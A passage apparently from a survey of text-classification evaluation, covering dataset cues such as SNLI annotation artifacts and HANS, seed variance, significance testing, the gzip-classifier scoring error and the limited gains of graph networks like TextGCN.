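Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a hate-speech dataset whose posts contained 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, mostly slurs, 0.490 bits remained. A model can therefore do well on this dataset by looking for a short list of words, but it will miss hate speech that doesn't contain them.

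The result always depends on the family of models. Even if BERT gains little from word order on SNLI, a better model might gain more. The estimates also contain error because they come from finite samples. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on this error. The bound typically halves when the sample is four times as large, and it is looser for more complex model families. Overfitting can also distort the estimates. After ten passes through the SNLI training data, usable information had fallen to its lowest level for all four models that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested, while accuracy had barely declined.

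The method is still in use. *Data Checklist* (2024), for example, turns such comparisons into unit tests for datasets, like the small automatic checks programmers run on their code.

### Predicting difficulty from statistics

Collins, Rozanov and Zhang (2018), in *Evolutionary Data Measures*, studied whether a dataset's statistics can predict how well a model will do on it before training a model on it. They trained 12 models on 78 datasets of short texts, calculated 48 statistics for each dataset, and used an algorithm to search for sums of these statistics that tracked the models' macro-F1 scores.

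The best sums had a correlation of about −0.88 with the scores. The version they recommend adds up five statistics:

- the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words
- class diversity, which rises with the number of labels and with how evenly the texts are spread over them
- class imbalance, the sum over labels of the gap between a label's actual share of the texts and an equal share
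- the similarity of word frequencies in the two most similar classes
- the overlap between the most frequent words of different classes, measured as mutual information

With two labels, a 90/10 split gives an imbalance of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and an even split gives 0. Class diversity alone had a correlation of only −0.64 with the scores. The best correlation was −0.73 without any measure of diversity or balance, and also −0.73 without any measure of similarity between classes. Leaving out the measures of text complexity hardly changed the best correlation.

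Having many labels doesn't by itself make a dataset difficult. Collins and colleagues made an artificial dataset with 1,000 labels, in which every text with a given label was the same random string. By their formula the dataset was extremely difficult, but every model scored 100%. Real datasets with more labels are probably harder because their labels tend to be more difficult to tell apart, as four-star and five-star reviews are.

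The formula also doesn't help much in predicting which model will do best. On the eight datasets of Zhang and colleagues, it correlated about equally well with the scores of a bag of words (−0.87) and a character network (−0.86). It gives AG News and Amazon polarity the same difficulty, 3.29, but n-grams score two points higher than character networks on the first and three points lower on the second. Collins and colleagues suggest using the formula to decide whether a dataset needs a complex model, but they didn't test that use.

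Finding the cause of a model's lead this way would be harder still, because we can test many statistics on only a few benchmarks. Suppose we rank five datasets by BERT's lead over an SVM and look for a statistic that puts them in the same order or exactly the reverse. A statistic unrelated to the lead has a 1 in 60 chance of doing so. If we try 48 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. Collins and colleagues had 78 datasets, which helps, but they made 51 of them by combining others, so the 78 aren't independent.

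Experiments that change one property of one dataset, such as its size or word order, are much better evidence than results on more benchmarks. Some properties, such as a sentiment task and a short list of labels, tend to occur together, and more benchmarks wouldn't separate them.

### Wrong labels and familiar texts

Usable information can help find mislabelled examples. For each example, Ethayarajh and colleagues calculated how many bits the text adds to the log-probability of the recorded label. A negative score means the model would have predicted that label better without the text. They judged several of the lowest-scoring sentences in CoLA to be mislabelled. One of these, "Cynthia chewed.", is recorded as ungrammatical and scored −3.5 bits, which means that BERT gave the recorded label about one-eleventh of the probability it gave without the sentence.

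Labelling errors can account for only a small part of the difference between datasets. Collins and colleagues read 100 reviews that a model had misclassified in the Stanford film-review dataset from which SST-2 is derived. Of these, 8 had wrong labels, 48 contained both strong praise and strong criticism, and 22 were sarcastic.

Arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If a share e of the labels in a two-label test set is wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of a will score a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, and the gap between two classifiers will shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a true lead of nine points would look like 7.2 points. For it to look like one point, 44% of labels would have to be wrong. R8 can't have nearly that many random errors, since an SVM agrees with 97.2% of its labels. This calculation doesn't cover errors in the training labels, which could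 mislead one kind of model more than another.

Overlap with pretraining text is the least tested of the candidate explanations. A pretrained model might do well on a dataset because it was pretrained on the same or very similar texts. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, and DBPedia's texts are Wikipedia summaries. Yet in Scherp and colleagues' comparison, BERT beat a bag-of-words network by only 2.8 points (97.7 to 94.9) on a version of DBPedia with 298 categories, compared with 14 points on Reddit comments. This suggests that overlap isn't the main reason for BERT's lead, but the evidence is weak because the bag-of-words network's high score on DBPedia left little room for improvement.

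The concern is more serious for large language models, whose training text may include published test sets and their labels. A direct test would compare a model's lead on texts published before its training data ends with its lead on texts published afterwards, with all the texts drawn from one source and labelled by the same annotators.

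## Do classifiers learn the task or cues in the dataset?

A classifier can score well on a dataset without learning the task it is supposed to represent. It may rely on a dataset cue, a feature that predicts the label in that dataset but isn't part of the task. Many of the best-documented cues come from SNLI. Crowd workers for SNLI read an image caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences about it (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false.

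Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, identified the shortcuts people used to write these sentences quickly. For a true sentence, people replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason. For a false one, they used a negation or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the pictures showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, because they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence for "Two dogs are running through a field".

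Suppose workers write 1,000 entailed hypotheses and 1,000 contradictory ones, and use "not" in 10% of the first group and 80% of the second. A rule that labels a hypothesis "contradiction" if it contains "not" and "entailment" if it doesn't gets 900 + 800 of the 2,000 right, or 85%, without using the premises. It also scores about 85% on a test set made from a random fifth of the pairs, because the same people wrote those pairs with the same habits. A classifier that compares the premise with the hypothesis and gets 85% right would have the same score. To tell the two apart, we need pairs in which "not" is equally common under both labels, where the rule's accuracy falls to 50%.

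Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, modelled an annotator's habit as selection. A word starts out equally common under two labels, but whenever it turns up with label A, the annotator discards the text with probability r and draws another. For every text with the word and label B, an average of 1 − r texts with the word and label A remain, so B's share is 1/(2 − r), whatever the size of the dataset. In our example, "not" goes with contradiction in 800 of 900 cases, which corresponds to r = 7/8. A larger dataset does make weak cues easier to detect, for researchers and presumably for models. If a word goes with one label 52% of the time, that is 0.4 standard errors from an even split after 100 occurrences and 4 after 10,000.

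### Classifying with half of the input

A simple way to look for cues is to hide the part of the input that the task requires. Gururangan and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It scored 67.0%, while always giving the most common label scored 34.3%. On MNLI, a later dataset with premises from several genres, the two scores were 53.9% and 35.4%.

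Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also tested a recurrent network that was given only the hypothesis, using ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. On one dataset, which had been converted automatically from another task, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models given both texts was 80.6%. The relative gains over guessing the most common label were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the only two datasets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses.

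These results show that the cues exist, but a model that sees both texts doesn't have to use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best full model they tried scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues. That is plausible, but the hard pairs may be hard for other reasons, and a model that mostly ignored the premise would score far below 72.7% on them.

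Removing the easy pairs from the training data wouldn't solve the problem. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word will be entailed or neutral, so the word will become a cue for those labels.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found a case where cues seem to explain all of a model's performance. In their task, a model receives a claim and a reason and chooses which of two statements connects them. For the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason "People can choose not to use Google", the right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google". BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below people untrained in the task.

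But BERT scored up to 71% when it saw only the two statements, without the claim or the reason. One cue was the word "not". In 64% of the examples, only one of the statements contained it, and that statement was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then balanced the test set by adding a copy of each example with the claim negated, which makes the other statement the right one. A model that judges the statements alone picks the same one both times and scores exactly 50%. On the balanced set, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

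Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The balanced test supports this conclusion for a model trained on this dataset, which has only 1,210 training examples, but it doesn't show that BERT couldn't learn the task from better data.

### Overlapping words

Some cues appear only when two texts are compared. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI learn to predict "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They found 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could classify those correctly with another simple rule.

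The 261 exceptions make up less than 0.1% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, so a test set of 10,000 pairs from the same source would contain about seven. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. In half of the pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis. In the other half it doesn't, and a model will be wrong if it follows one of three rules:

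- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

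"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested BERT and three older models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. All four models were almost always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis and mostly scored below 10% when it didn't, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowd workers also found HANS hard, but they scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others, so their mistakes didn't come from assuming that shared words mean entailment.

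The problem seems to come more from the training data than from the architecture. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. However, it partly learned another shortcut from these pairs. In one experiment, they included passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis but left out those that do, and BERT then misclassified every passive sentence that does.

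HANS may also exaggerate how much models rely on overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on non-entailed pairs with high overlap from HANS but 93.6% on such pairs from MNLI. They point out that HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences with "probably", so a low score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. But the MNLI pairs are a weaker test, because up to a fifth of the words in a hypothesis can be missing from the premise, and just one of these, such as "never", may reveal the label.

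### One hundred classifiers with nearly the same score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

The table below gives their accuracy in percent on MNLI and on five kinds of HANS pair. In all five, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it.

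| Test | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
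| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

On MNLI, the runs had similar scores and mostly gave the same answers, with two runs agreeing on 93.1% of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 runs got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. These results give no reason to expect that one run gets two thirds of the subject-object swaps right and another gets none.

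Across the five kinds of pair together, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Every run still got at least 93% of the corresponding entailed pairs right, so the best runs were often telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones rather than guessing. On HANS pairs that target the subsequence and constituent rules, the runs varied less and all did badly. None scored above 14% on the subsequence pairs or 24% on the constituent pairs.

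The question of what BERT learns from MNLI therefore has no single answer. Two classifiers with the same architecture, data and score can follow noticeably different rules, and a researcher who trains one and examines it closely may be describing an accident of that run. The 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the first HANS paper is a low result by this standard, since the average over 100 runs is 19%. (Benchmark scores can also vary between runs, which is a separate problem.)

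McCoy and colleagues think that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, so small chance differences determine which one a run ends up with. Later work supports this. It used a test called *mode connectivity*, which checks whether one can move between two networks' weights without passing through settings that fit the data much worse. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that other researchers used this test to sort the same 100 classifiers into groups, and that the groups almost exactly matched the division between runs that did relatively well on lexical overlap and runs that failed.

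### Keywords in topic and sentiment datasets

Inference datasets are unusual because crowd workers wrote half of each example specifically for the dataset. Film reviews and scientific abstracts existed before anyone collected them into datasets, so a word that predicts the label is more likely to be relevant to the task. In *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018) tested whether classifiers of such texts combine the meanings of words or just look for keywords.

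They used a simple word-count classifier to find the phrases most typical of each label, then linked every text to the phrases it contains. The largest connected group of texts became the training set and the rest became the test set, so no chosen phrase for a label appears in both. For artificial intelligence papers, for example, "reinforcement learning" is in the training abstracts and "bayesian networks" is in the test abstracts. The table compares accuracy on this split with accuracy on a random one.

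| Texts | Labels | Linear model, random split | Linear model, keyword split | Recurrent network, random split | Recurrent network, keyword split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, by polarity | 2 | 90.5 | 80.6 | 91.4 | 83.1 |
| Film reviews, by rating | 5 | 60.0 | 41.9 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Scientific abstracts, by field | 127 | 65.2 | 40.6 | 67.8 | 46.5 |

The recurrent network loses 8, 16 and 21 points, only slightly less than the linear model. Although it reads words in order, it seems to depend on the key phrases almost as heavily. Training can reduce this dependence a little. When Sachan and colleagues randomly hid the words that most influenced training, the network improved by about three points on each keyword split and lost less than a point on the random splits.

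This is weaker evidence against composition than it seems. A person who had never come across the phrase "bayesian networks" would also find those abstracts harder to classify. The procedure also puts texts that share common key phrases into the training set, which leaves texts with few or no such phrases for the test set. Those texts may be harder for any reader, and Sachan and colleagues didn't measure how well people classify them.

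### When is a telling word a cue?

It also isn't obvious that "bayesian networks" should count as a cue. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that in a test of language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is a cue. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that using the correlation is sensible if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately, but they object to treating the resulting score as evidence that a model understands how people express opinions.

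By this standard, many words in SNLI are cues, even "for", "to" and "near". Gardner and colleagues tested whether a fine-tuned encoder had learned these cues by giving it one word at a time. The predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a strong statistical link to that label than for words with a weak one. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may differ in real sentences.

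Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition groups together two very different kinds of words. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the label the same, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" flips it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as a criticism. A classifier that relies on "pizza" will probably fail on new data, while one that relies on "amazing" will mostly work.

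Eisenstein also shows that a dataset could rarely meet the strict standard. In his toy grammar, a word like "delicious" is uninformative only if "wasn't delicious" is as common in negative sentences as "was delicious" is in positive ones. Real language has far more such conditions, so nearly every word will be correlated with some label. Deciding which correlations are harmful then requires knowledge of the task, which word counts can't supply. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that rebalancing data to remove correlations leaves cues behind if done too little and throws away meaningful signal if done too much.

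Joshi and colleagues make the distinction more precise with two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes if we replace the feature with something else that fits. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label produces the label in question. "Titanic" in a film review has low values for both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a classifier has to use it, but only together with the words around it.

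Most of the cues in this section, including negation and word overlap, are of the second kind, which makes it harder to tell when a classifier is relying on them. We can replace "Titanic" with another title and check that the prediction stays the same, but replacing "not" should often change the prediction.

### Editing texts to expose cues

One solution is to change what determines a text's label and keep most of the rest. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, with no unnecessary changes. Each revised review keeps its film, its genre and most of its wording. If horror films got mostly bad reviews in the original data, "horror" predicts a good review in the revised data. The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent network.

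| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 55.7 |
| Revised | 62.5 | 89.1 |
| Both | 81.7 | 92.0 |

A network trained on either the original or the revised reviews fails on the other kind. If it had learned only what makes a review positive, it would do about equally well on both. The failure is what we would expect if the network relied on cues that the revision reversed. Training on both kinds cancels those cues out. BERT lost less accuracy on reviews, but on SNLI it lost more than 30 points when workers had revised the premises.

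*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed similar edits, but only for testing. Experts, ideally the people who made the dataset, change test texts slightly, usually so that the label changes. The original and its variants form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set if it gets every text right. Across ten datasets, models scored up to 25% lower on the edited texts than on the original test sets. Roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work.

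Consistency is a demanding measure even for a model that uses no cues. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each text right, independently of the others, it will get all four texts right in only 66% of four-text sets. Contrast sets also can't prove that a model has learned the task, because experts can write only a few of the possible variants.

### Learning from exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pretrained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. A network with BERT's architecture but no pretraining, trained on MNLI, scored 49.9% on HANS overall, about the same as always answering "entailment". BERT-base scored 62.5% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%.

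Pretraining seems to help these models mainly by letting them learn from a few exceptions, the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, rather than by teaching them grammar they can apply directly. Tu and colleagues counted only 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They removed growing portions of MNLI's training data, starting with the non-entailed pairs that had the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

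Models also need longer to learn from the exceptions. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the ordinary test score levels off is therefore probably too soon. McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs all ended after three passes, so longer training might have raised their HANS scores.

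A few hundred exceptions to a cue aren't always enough to stop a model from relying on it. The paraphrase dataset QQP has 247 pairs of questions that share exactly the same words but differ in meaning. After training on QQP, BERT-base scored only 36.1% on the high-overlap pairs in PAWS, and larger models did little better. Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on about 12,000 examples each from HANS and PAWS. Accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer and grammatically more complex, so models probably need many more exceptions.

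### Newer models

These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do on the same tests, but the cues are still in the datasets. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports "non-trivial" accuracy for ELECTRA, a somewhat newer encoder than BERT, trained on hypotheses alone. Fine-tuning reinforces whatever predicts the training labels, so a more capable model may learn more easily from exceptions to a cue but may also detect subtler cues. Niven and Kao saw signs of this in BERT, which relied less on "not" than weaker models did and more on other cues.

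A prompted model that sees no labelled examples can still rely on associations from pretraining. The clearest measurement of this is in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on questions about images. The model answered 80.5% of questions correctly for ordinary images but only 42.9% for images with misleading features. Asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference, while warning it about such features raised the lower score to 58.1%. Text classification may be different, but this result is a reason not to assume that prompting avoids the problem.

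Language models can also help find cues. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false rule that a program can check on any text. Another language model then edits texts into counterfactual versions. This method could find cues that nobody had thought to look for, but the first model still has to separate them from patterns that are part of the task. If it mistakes a misleading pattern for a legitimate one, the audit may never test that pattern.

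## Can a benchmark gain be credited to one part of a model?

A new classifier may score higher because of better tuning, a lucky training run, more pretraining data or a scoring mistake, though the paper introducing it usually credits whatever is new in its design. The gain may also disappear on new texts. So we need to know whether a gain is real before asking which part of the model caused it.

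### One model, many scores

Scherp and colleagues collected published scores for BERT-base and found that they ranged from 60.5% to 73.5% on ohsumed and from 76.1% to 86.9% on MR. The lowest scores on both datasets come from the paper that introduced GLTC, a graph-based classifier. In that paper, GLTC beats BERT by 11 points on ohsumed and 4 on MR. But GLTC falls 2 points short on ohsumed and 7 on MR when compared with the best BERT-base scores that Scherp and colleagues obtained themselves.

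The GLTC paper doesn't give BERT's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Scherp and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate, lowered BERT's scores in that paper. Excluding the GLTC paper, BERT's scores on MR are within about a point of each other, but those on ohsumed still range from 65.7% to 73.5%. Two groups that used the same learning rate got 65.7% and 71.5% on ohsumed, so other details of their set-ups must matter too.

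Small changes to the learning rate can have large effects. DistilBERT scored 69.1% on ohsumed with a rate of 0.00005 and 71.7% with a rate of 0.000045. Each score is an average of five runs, and individual runs typically differed from the average by about half a point, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The same change made no difference on MR.

In the main comparison, BERT-base led the trigram SVM on ohsumed by 2.2 points, and with a better learning rate it leads by 4.2. But Scherp and colleagues ran the SVM with its default settings, so we don't know how large the lead would be if both models were tuned equally.

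### Lucky runs

Training also depends on chance, because a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples are set by a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) showed that seeds can reverse a published ranking. They studied two networks that find names in text by labeling every word. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 of 91.21 for their network and concluded that it was significantly better than one by Lample and colleagues, which scored 90.94.

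Reimers and Gurevych ran the first network 86 times and the second 41 times, changing only the seed. The median scores were 90.64 and 90.81, so the order was reversed, and none of the 86 runs reached 91.21. The networks differ mainly in how they build a word's vector from its letters, one with a convolutional network and the other with a recurrent one. With everything else equal, the two methods did about equally well on this task, so there was no gain to credit to the convolutional part.

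Researchers often pick the run that does best on validation data, which are labelled texts set aside for such choices, but that run may not do best on the test set. The second network's best run on validation data scored 90.31 on the test set, while its second-best run scored 91.00.

The scores of fine-tuned encoders also depend on the random seed, mostly on small datasets. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 625 times on each of RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and 225 times on SST-2. Their best run on RTE scored 77.3%, compared with 70.0% and 70.4% in two earlier papers on the same model. Their best run on MRPC beat the published scores of RoBERTa and two other newer encoders, none of which got hundreds of tries in this experiment. The standard deviation between runs was 6.9 points on RTE, partly because some runs failed to learn the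 task. It was 0.3 points on SST-2, which has 67,000 training sentences.

These are validation scores, and RTE's validation set has only 277 examples. On a set that small, a model with a true accuracy of 70% can easily score anywhere from 65% to 75%. Some of the seven-point improvement is therefore probably luck.

A fair comparison must account for how many runs each model had. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score from n runs, for a range of n, because which model is better can depend on n. Suppose model A always scores 85, while model B scores 80 or 88 with equal probability. With one run each, A is ahead on average, by 85 to 84. With two runs each, B has a 75% chance of reaching 88 at least once, so its expected best score is 86, which is higher than A's 85.

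Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the proposed estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because it allows the same run to be drawn twice. If B's two runs scored 80 and 88, the estimate for the best of two would be 86, although the better run scored 88. Averaged over every pair of results B could produce, the estimate is 85 instead of the correct 86. They also derived an unbiased alternative.

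### Is half a point a real difference?

Suppose a new model beats an old one by half a point on R8. The test set has 2,189 texts, so the new model gets 11 more of them right. To find out whether that could be chance, we need to know on how many texts only one of the models is right. Say the new model alone is right on 28 texts and the old one alone on 17. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for this purpose, uses only these 45 texts:

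χ² = (28 − 17)² / (28 + 17) = 121 / 45 ≈ 2.69

If the models were equally good, each of the 45 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either model, and a value of at least 2.69 would occur about 10% of the time. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 14%.) By the usual 5% standard, the gain isn't significant. But if the models had disagreed on only 25 texts, split 18 to 7, the same half-point gain would have had a p-value of about 0.03. To judge a small gain, researchers therefore need each model's predictions for the individual texts as well as the two accuracy scores.

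BERT's lead of 18 texts over the trigram SVM on R8 is probably statistically significant. The SVM gets about 61 texts wrong and BERT about 43. If they share at least 10 of these errors, there are at most 84 texts that only one of them gets wrong, which is few enough for a lead of 18 to be significant. BERT's lead over the best SVM in that comparison is about two texts, which is too small to be significant however the errors overlap.

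A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it will detect one, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With 45 disagreements on R8, that takes a true lead of about 19 texts, or 0.9 points. Card and colleagues made similar estimates for the GLUE tasks, based on the best models of May 2020:

| Task | Test examples | Lead needed for 80% power | Average gain in papers claiming an improvement |
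|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

They suggested that researchers enlarge the test sets of MRPC and SST-2 or stop using them to compare models.

Small test sets also exaggerate statistically significant gains. With 45 disagreements on R8, no lead below 0.6 points is significant, so if the true lead is 0.2 points, any significant lead overstates it at least threefold.

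McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but training the same designs with another random seed would produce different networks. Showing that one design is better than the other requires several runs of each, with different seeds, and a large enough test set.

### The gzip classifier

A gain can also come from a scoring mistake. *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that has no trained parameters and relies on gzip, a common file compression program. Gzip saves space on repeated strings, so two texts that share many strings take little more space compressed together than one of them does alone. The classifier compares a new text with every training text in this way and takes the label from the two closest. The paper reported that it beat BERT on several datasets, including news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili.

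The two texts closest to a test text may have different labels, and the classifier then has to choose between them. Ken Schutte examined the published code and found that it counted the test text as correctly classified if either label was right. Suppose both neighbours have the right label for 60% of the test texts, exactly one does for 25%, and neither does for 15%. Breaking ties at random gives an accuracy of 60 + 12.5 = 72.5%, but the published code would report 85%. Much of the method's apparent advantage over BERT, which was scored on one prediction per text, came from this difference.

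Scherp and colleagues list scores for a compression classifier that uses only the single closest text, so ties between labels can't arise. It scores 96.5% on R8, one point below an SVM that uses single words, and 81.4% on 20ng, two points below. On ohsumed it scores 43.5%, compared with 67.4% for the SVM and 71.5% for BERT. Shared strings seem to be enough for easy topics but not for telling diseases apart, as ohsumed requires.

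### What did text graphs contribute?

Graph-based classifiers show how tuning and test conditions can combine to make a new component look better than it is. The best-known example is TextGCN, which Yao, Mao and Luo (2018), in *Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, introduced. It turns a whole collection into one graph, with a node for every word and every text. Edges connect each text to its words, weighted by TF-IDF. Other edges connect words that occur near each other unusually often, weighted by their pointwise mutual information:

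PMI(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ]

Here p(i) is the share of 20-word windows that contain word i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both. If two words each appear in 1% of the windows and appear together in 0.1%, they co-occur ten times as often as they would by chance, so their edge has weight log 10. Pairs with a PMI of zero or less get no edge.

Every node starts with its own learned vector. Each layer of the network then computes a new vector for each node from a weighted sum of the vectors of that node and its neighbours. As Galke and Scherp point out, the first layer is essentially a bag-of-words network, because it represents a text by a weighted sum of its word vectors, plus a vector for the text itself. The second layer adds information from related words and other texts that share words with it.

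The graph also includes the test texts, though not their labels, so TextGCN's training uses information about which words occur in the texts it will have to classify. *HeteGCN* (Ragesh, Sellamanickam and colleagues, 2020) compared TextGCN with logistic regression, a linear model on TF-IDF scores, both with and without access to the test texts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and conditions | 20ng | R8 | R52 | ohsumed | MR |
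|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Results of Yao and colleagues** | | | | | |
| Logistic regression, default settings | 83.2 | 93.7 | 87.0 | 54.7 | 74.6 |
| TextGCN | 86.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 68.4 | 76.7 |
| **Results of Ragesh and colleagues, test texts available** | | | | | |
| Logistic regression, tuned | 84.8 | 97.3 | 93.4 | 65.9 | 77.0 |
| TextGCN | 85.9 | 96.7 | 93.8 | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| **Results of Ragesh and colleagues, test texts unseen** | | | | | |
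| Logistic regression | 83.7 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| TextGCN | 80.9 | 94.0 | 89.4 | 56.3 | 74.6 |

Yao and colleagues ran their baselines with default settings, and TextGCN beat logistic regression by almost 14 points on ohsumed. When Ragesh and colleagues tuned how strongly logistic regression penalises large weights, TextGCN's lead on ohsumed fell to about two points. When neither model had access to the test texts, TextGCN did worse than logistic regression on four of the five datasets.

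Some of TextGCN's drop comes from adapting it to unseen texts, because it learns a separate vector for each text during training and has none for a new one. HeteGCN, a simpler graph network by Ragesh and colleagues, learns vectors only for words. It dropped less and beat logistic regression on four of the five datasets.

But logistic regression was a weak baseline in that last comparison. Scherp and colleagues also ran the SVM on single words without access to the test texts, and it scored four points higher than logistic regression on R8 and six points higher on ohsumed. The SVM beat TextGCN on all five datasets and HeteGCN on all but 20ng.

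The graph does contribute to accuracy. In *Understanding Graph Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Han, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained TextGCN with different sets of edges, keeping the test texts in the graph. Adding edges between words raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.0 points on every dataset. Also adding edges between similar texts changed it by at most 0.4 points.

Scherp and colleagues suggest that text graphs help so little because a graph built from texts can't contain information that the texts lack. This is true in the standard sense of information, but a graph could still make word associations easier for a small network to use. Better evidence that the graphs add little is that, with thousands of labelled texts, a linear model on word counts does at least as well as these graph networks.

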